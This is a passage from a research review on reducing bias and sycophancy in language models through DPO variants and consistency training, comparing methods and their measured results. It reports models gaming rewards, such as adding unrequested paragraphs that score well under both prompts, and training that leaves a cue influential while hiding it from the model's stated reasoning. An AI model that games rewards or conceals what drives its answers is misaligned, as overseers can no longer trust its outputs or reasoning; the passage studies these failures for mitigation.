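Preventing a model from earning high rewards in one way does not stop it from earning them in other ways. For example, Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model began adding unrequested paragraphs about gender or race. Demir and colleagues suggest that such paragraphs score well under both prompts, so averaging the two rewards does not discourage them.

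This evidence comes from free text. A classifier that outputs only a label cannot add extra paragraphs, but it could still switch to another cue. A model trained to ignore a stated ethnicity might rely more on names or dialect if these still helped it predict the reward. These studies did not test for that switch, but measuring sensitivity to names, dialect and text length before and after training on the stated cue would be an easy check.

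### What each method needs

The methods differ in what an institution must have before it can use them.

| Method | Correct answers | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing-DPO | Yes | Each prompt with and without the cue |
| BiasDPO | No | Written pairs of biased and unbiased answers |
| DPO with random identities | No | Ordinary preference pairs and a list of identities |
| Gender-only DPO | Yes | Questions about the chosen attribute |
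| C2PO | Yes | A stronger model and a named shortcut |
| Paired-prompt GRPO | No | A reward model, matched prompts and a decision on when identity matters |
| Judges with planted cues | Yes | A stronger model to write misleading answers |
| GRPO with balanced cues | Yes | Cues that favour right and wrong answers equally often |

Rewarding a model for correct answers helps prevent it from giving the same output for every input, but correct answers are expensive to collect. Paired-prompt GRPO uses a reward model instead, which can have a demographic bias of its own and may apply a specialised rubric poorly. A school district with several thousand expert scores would do better to use them as the reward.

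Knowing the cue in advance is the harder requirement for a moderation system. Demir and colleagues can change "she" to "he" with a list of words and rules, but their rules don't change names or implicit cues. Their reward comparisons would therefore not yet work for posts in dialect.

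## Consistency training and what it teaches

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a cue the way it answers the same prompt without the cue. Like Debiasing-DPO, it takes its target from the model's own answer to the cue-free prompt (the clean answer), but it needs no rejected answer and usually no correct labels. Most of the evidence comes from cues that suggest an answer, such as "I think the answer is B", rather than cues about gender or ethnicity.

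### Text, activations, attention and rates

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match the output text. The untrained model π₀ answers the clean prompt x, and ordinary fine-tuning then makes that answer, y, more probable when the prompt also contains the cue c:

loss = −log π(y|x, c)

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, match the model's activations. If h is the list of activations for one word at one layer, and h₀ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model, then

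loss = average of ‖h(x, c) − h₀(x)‖²

The average covers every layer, but only the words that the two prompts share at the end. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

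Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train the model to keep its attention patterns the same with and without the cue. As a model processes each word, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the words so far, which determines where the head takes information from. The loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these weights with and without the cue. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

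Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model gives a particular answer. The model answers both versions of a question many times. Let a be the share of answers that pick the suggested option when the cue is present, and b the share that pick it when the cue is absent. For each answer to the version with the cue, T is 1 if it picks that option and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then uses

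reward = −(a − b) × (T − a)

If a is 0.40 and b is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue receives a reward of −0.21 and any other answer receives 0.14. Once a equals b, every reward is zero. For graded scores, Imran and colleagues propose summing one such reward for each possible score. Matching only the average would not be enough, because a model that always answers 4 has the same average as one that splits its answers evenly between 3 and 5.

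### What the clean answer passes on

Text matching has a safer target than DPO. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when the model answers prompts with the cue exactly as the original model answered them without it, whereas DPO with a low β can overcorrect. The model is also less likely to collapse into giving the same answer every time, because a constant answer fits the targets badly as long as the original model's ratings without the cue differ from lesson to lesson.

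Rate matching lacks this protection. The rate b comes from the model in training, not from a frozen copy, so a model that always gives the same answer has equal rates on every question, and nothing in training pushes it to change. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) observed this collapse in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They tried seven learning rates (the size of each training step) on Gemma 2 2B. At five of them, the model gave the same letter, or no readable answer, to at least 95% of the validation questions. Imran and colleagues offer an optional extra reward that holds b near its starting value. It prevented the collapse at one of those five learning rates but not at two higher ones.

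In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend training for accuracy and consistency together, because consistency alone has trivial solutions. They list social bias among the problems this approach could address. In Debiasing-DPO, the fine-tuning term on experts' scores trains the model for accuracy.

The model also learns every error in its clean answers, including any penalty for a teacher's dialect, because the dialect appears in both versions of the prompt. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, only 45% of Gemma's clean answers and 53% of Llama's were correct.

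One can filter out bad targets. In a related experiment on harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model had refused in their plain form. The equivalent for lessons would be to keep transcripts where the clean rating is close to the expert's, but that requires expert scores, which one could train on directly. The risk is greatest when the model already has the fault that training should remove. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophantic models more sycophantic.

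### Results against suggested answers

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. They measured how much more often a model picked a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. When the user suggested an answer on new tasks, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3 after the training. Training GPT-3.5 only on prompts without cues reduced it to 16.

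The training carried over partly to eight other kinds of cue, for which the average excess fell from 43 points to 27. It did little against an argument for the wrong answer (67 to 59) or against the order of the options (51 to 49). The excess for the other cues fell by 37% when the training used many paraphrases of the suggestion, but by only 20% when it used a single wording.

Irpan and colleagues provide the closest comparison with preference pairs. Their DPO baseline uses the same kind of pairs as counterfactual DPO but has no term for correct labels. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

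| Model | Untrained | DPO | Activation matching | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini, by far the strongest model, more sycophantic. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so its chosen and rejected answers must often have had the same conclusion. DPO may then have made good answers less likely, as it did when both answers in a pair were refusals.

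Text matching improved Gemini modestly, by 3.2 points, while its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Activation matching made no clear difference to its sycophancy and lowered accuracy to 87.8%. Fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy to 66.4%, which is a good reason to use a model's own answers when no better ones are available.

### Whether the reasoning still mentions the cue

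A model trained by text matching may stop mentioning a cue that still affects it. The clean answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training on it makes such mentions less likely. Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained both models to resist an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on very hard exam questions with that cue and five others.

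The researchers looked at cases where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested option, and counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned the cue. After text matching, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often, and the same was true of the other cues on average. Training on clean prompts alone had no such effect. Rate matching, which rewards only the final answer, reduced GPT OSS's mentions of the trained cue but caused no significant drop in mentions of any of the five other cues.

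Text matching reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods were about equal for Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT OSS. Text matching made GPT OSS more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

These switch rates include some noise, because the researchers took only one answer to each version of a question. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the logs that Imran and colleagues released for one training run, the rate of switches towards the trained cue fell from 65% to about 14%. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the training, the rate fell only to about 36%.

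Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for text matching, but the model had to answer each of the 64 questions 256 times. This repeated sampling may be worthwhile when someone reads the reasoning to check for bias. If a system outputs only a score, training has no reasoning to distort. Debiasing-DPO carries the same risk of distorting reasoning as text matching, because its chosen reasoning also comes from a prompt without the cue.

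### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

The studies that introduced these four methods tested models only with suggestions of wrong answers. A model could pass such tests by learning to judge suggestions or by learning to ignore them. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions. They recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

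All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. On questions it could answer without a cue, Gemma followed a wrong suggestion 49.0% of the time before training and between 9.1% and 25.7% afterwards, depending on the method. Llama's rate fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% and 35.0%. The methods had a weaker effect on five other kinds of cue, and text matching did not reduce Llama's average for those.

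For the next comparison, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, text | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
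| Gemma, activations | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, attention | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, rates | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, text | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, activations | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, attention | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, rates | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to ignore suggestions rather than judge whether they were correct. The objective explains this, because each loss is lowest when the cue has no effect. On the 239 training questions where the suggestion was correct, the target was still the model's own clean answer, which disagreed with the suggestion on 144 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

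Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the targets for text matching. When the suggestion was correct, they replaced any wrong target with the right answer. When the suggestion was wrong, they kept only the targets that were right. On Gemma, the drop in following correct suggestions shrank from 38 points to 24, but the drop in following wrong suggestions also shrank, from 30 to 23. The training's effect had become weaker overall without becoming much more selective. The balanced-cue training by Wang, Zhao and colleagues did better, probably because it rewarded correct answers directly.

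### Moving the cue

In the training data, the suggestion always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then tested the suggestion in three other positions and measured the percentage by which each method reduced the model's following of wrong suggestions, compared with the original model.

| Model and method | Before question | Just before options | Just after options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
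| Gemma, text | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, activations | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, attention | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, rates | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, text | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, activations | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, attention | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, rates | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

The effect mostly disappeared when the suggestion came after the answer options, and text matching made Llama slightly more likely to follow suggestions placed there. Suggestions in this position also had more influence before training, but this doesn't explain the difference. Among suggestions that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, activation matching removed 82% of the influence when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after.

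Text matching worked better on suggestions at the end of the prompt when the training suggestions were put in all four places. It then removed 93% of their influence on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

Gautam and colleagues reported that attention matching left only about 2% of the sycophancy across five models. Gupta and colleagues found from the evaluation code that this test used new questions but the same cue wordings as in training. The result is therefore little evidence about how well the method works on other kinds of cue.

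### The model that preferred D

Rate matching worked less well on Gemma than it appeared to. After training, Gemma answered D on 54% of the test questions without a cue, and this preference for D made it seem resistant to suggestions.

For example, a model that always answers D gets a perfect score for resistance, even though its answers don't depend on the question or the cue. The test uses only questions that the model gets right without a cue, which for this model are the ones where D is correct. The wrong suggestion is therefore always A, B or C, so the model never follows it.

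Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by leaving out the questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter and counting every wrong answer as following the cue. Just after the options, Gemma's reduction with rate matching fell from 54% to 18%, below the 36% for text matching. Llama had no such strong preference, and its reduction with rate matching was still 63%.

### What remains inside the model

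Training did not remove the route by which suggestions reached the answer. In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads that carry a suggested letter to the model's output. For the errors that a cue still caused in the trained models, they reset only those heads to their values without the cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, compared with 82% in the untrained Gemma and 65% in the untrained Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

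For activation and attention matching, most of the change was in earlier layers. Copying the trained attention weights from one block of layers before these heads into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Copying the weights from the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Training seems to have weakened the signal that reaches the heads without changing how the heads process it.

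Text matching may work somewhat differently. Irpan and colleagues found that it moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Gautam and colleagues found that it shifted activations in a different direction than the methods that match internal quantities did. These findings are compatible with the result about the heads, since different changes can weaken the same signal.

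If the route is still there, later training could strengthen the signal again. When Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the finished models on ordinary instructions, all the models followed suggestions more often. The rate for Gemma trained with text matching rose from 11.6% to 18.5%. But the rate for Gemma without consistency training also rose, from 49.0% to 58.9%, so the increase was not clearly larger for the treated models. It would still be sensible to measure the bias again after any further training.

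### From suggested answers to social cues

A suggested answer names an option, but social cues such as "The Indian person said" or a teacher's lack of training don't name a label or rating. The model has to associate such a cue with an answer before the cue can affect its choice, so the heads that copy a suggested letter may play no part in social bias. The coach's stated rating in the classroom experiment is closer to a suggested answer because it names a score.

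The loss of selectivity is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the training objective rather than the kind of cue. When a cue is always irrelevant, as a teacher's training is to the rating of a lesson, this loss does almost no harm. When the cue is a coach's opinion, the harm depends on whether the district wants an independent check or the best estimate from all the evidence.

A model that gives the same answer whoever is speaking will misjudge some reclaimed slurs, which can be a serious problem in moderation. Training only on posts where the speaker's identity doesn't matter might avoid this, but the model would have to learn when to stop ignoring identity, and the experiments with suggested answers give little reason to expect that. It is safer to keep separate versions for separate tasks. Gupta and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that software can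 switch on or off, so a district could rate lessons with the adapter on and choose who needs a course with it off.

The effect of position matters to anyone whose software assembles prompts. Nam and Demszky put the sentence about the teacher before the transcript, the position where consistency training worked best on suggested answers. If a district trained a model on such prompts and later added teachers' records after the transcript, much of the bias could return. Testing the model on the same lessons, with the sentence before the transcript and then after it, would show whether this happens.

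The Response Matching experiment by Demir and colleagues is the closest test on demographic cues, and the method did well on forced choices. But the experiment compares two groups with each other rather than with a clean prompt, so it doesn't show whether the answer to a clean prompt is a good target for social cues.

Training on one social cue may not cover other cues for the same group. Tonneau and colleagues found that a stated race and a dialect often change a model's answers in different ways, so a model that has learned to ignore "The Black person said" could still judge African American English more harshly. Every sentence is also in some dialect, so there is no clean version without that cue. Rate matching can work without a clean version by pulling the rates for several versions of a text towards their average. However, someone would still have to write those versions without changing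 the meaning, and if the model misjudged all of them, training would preserve the average error.
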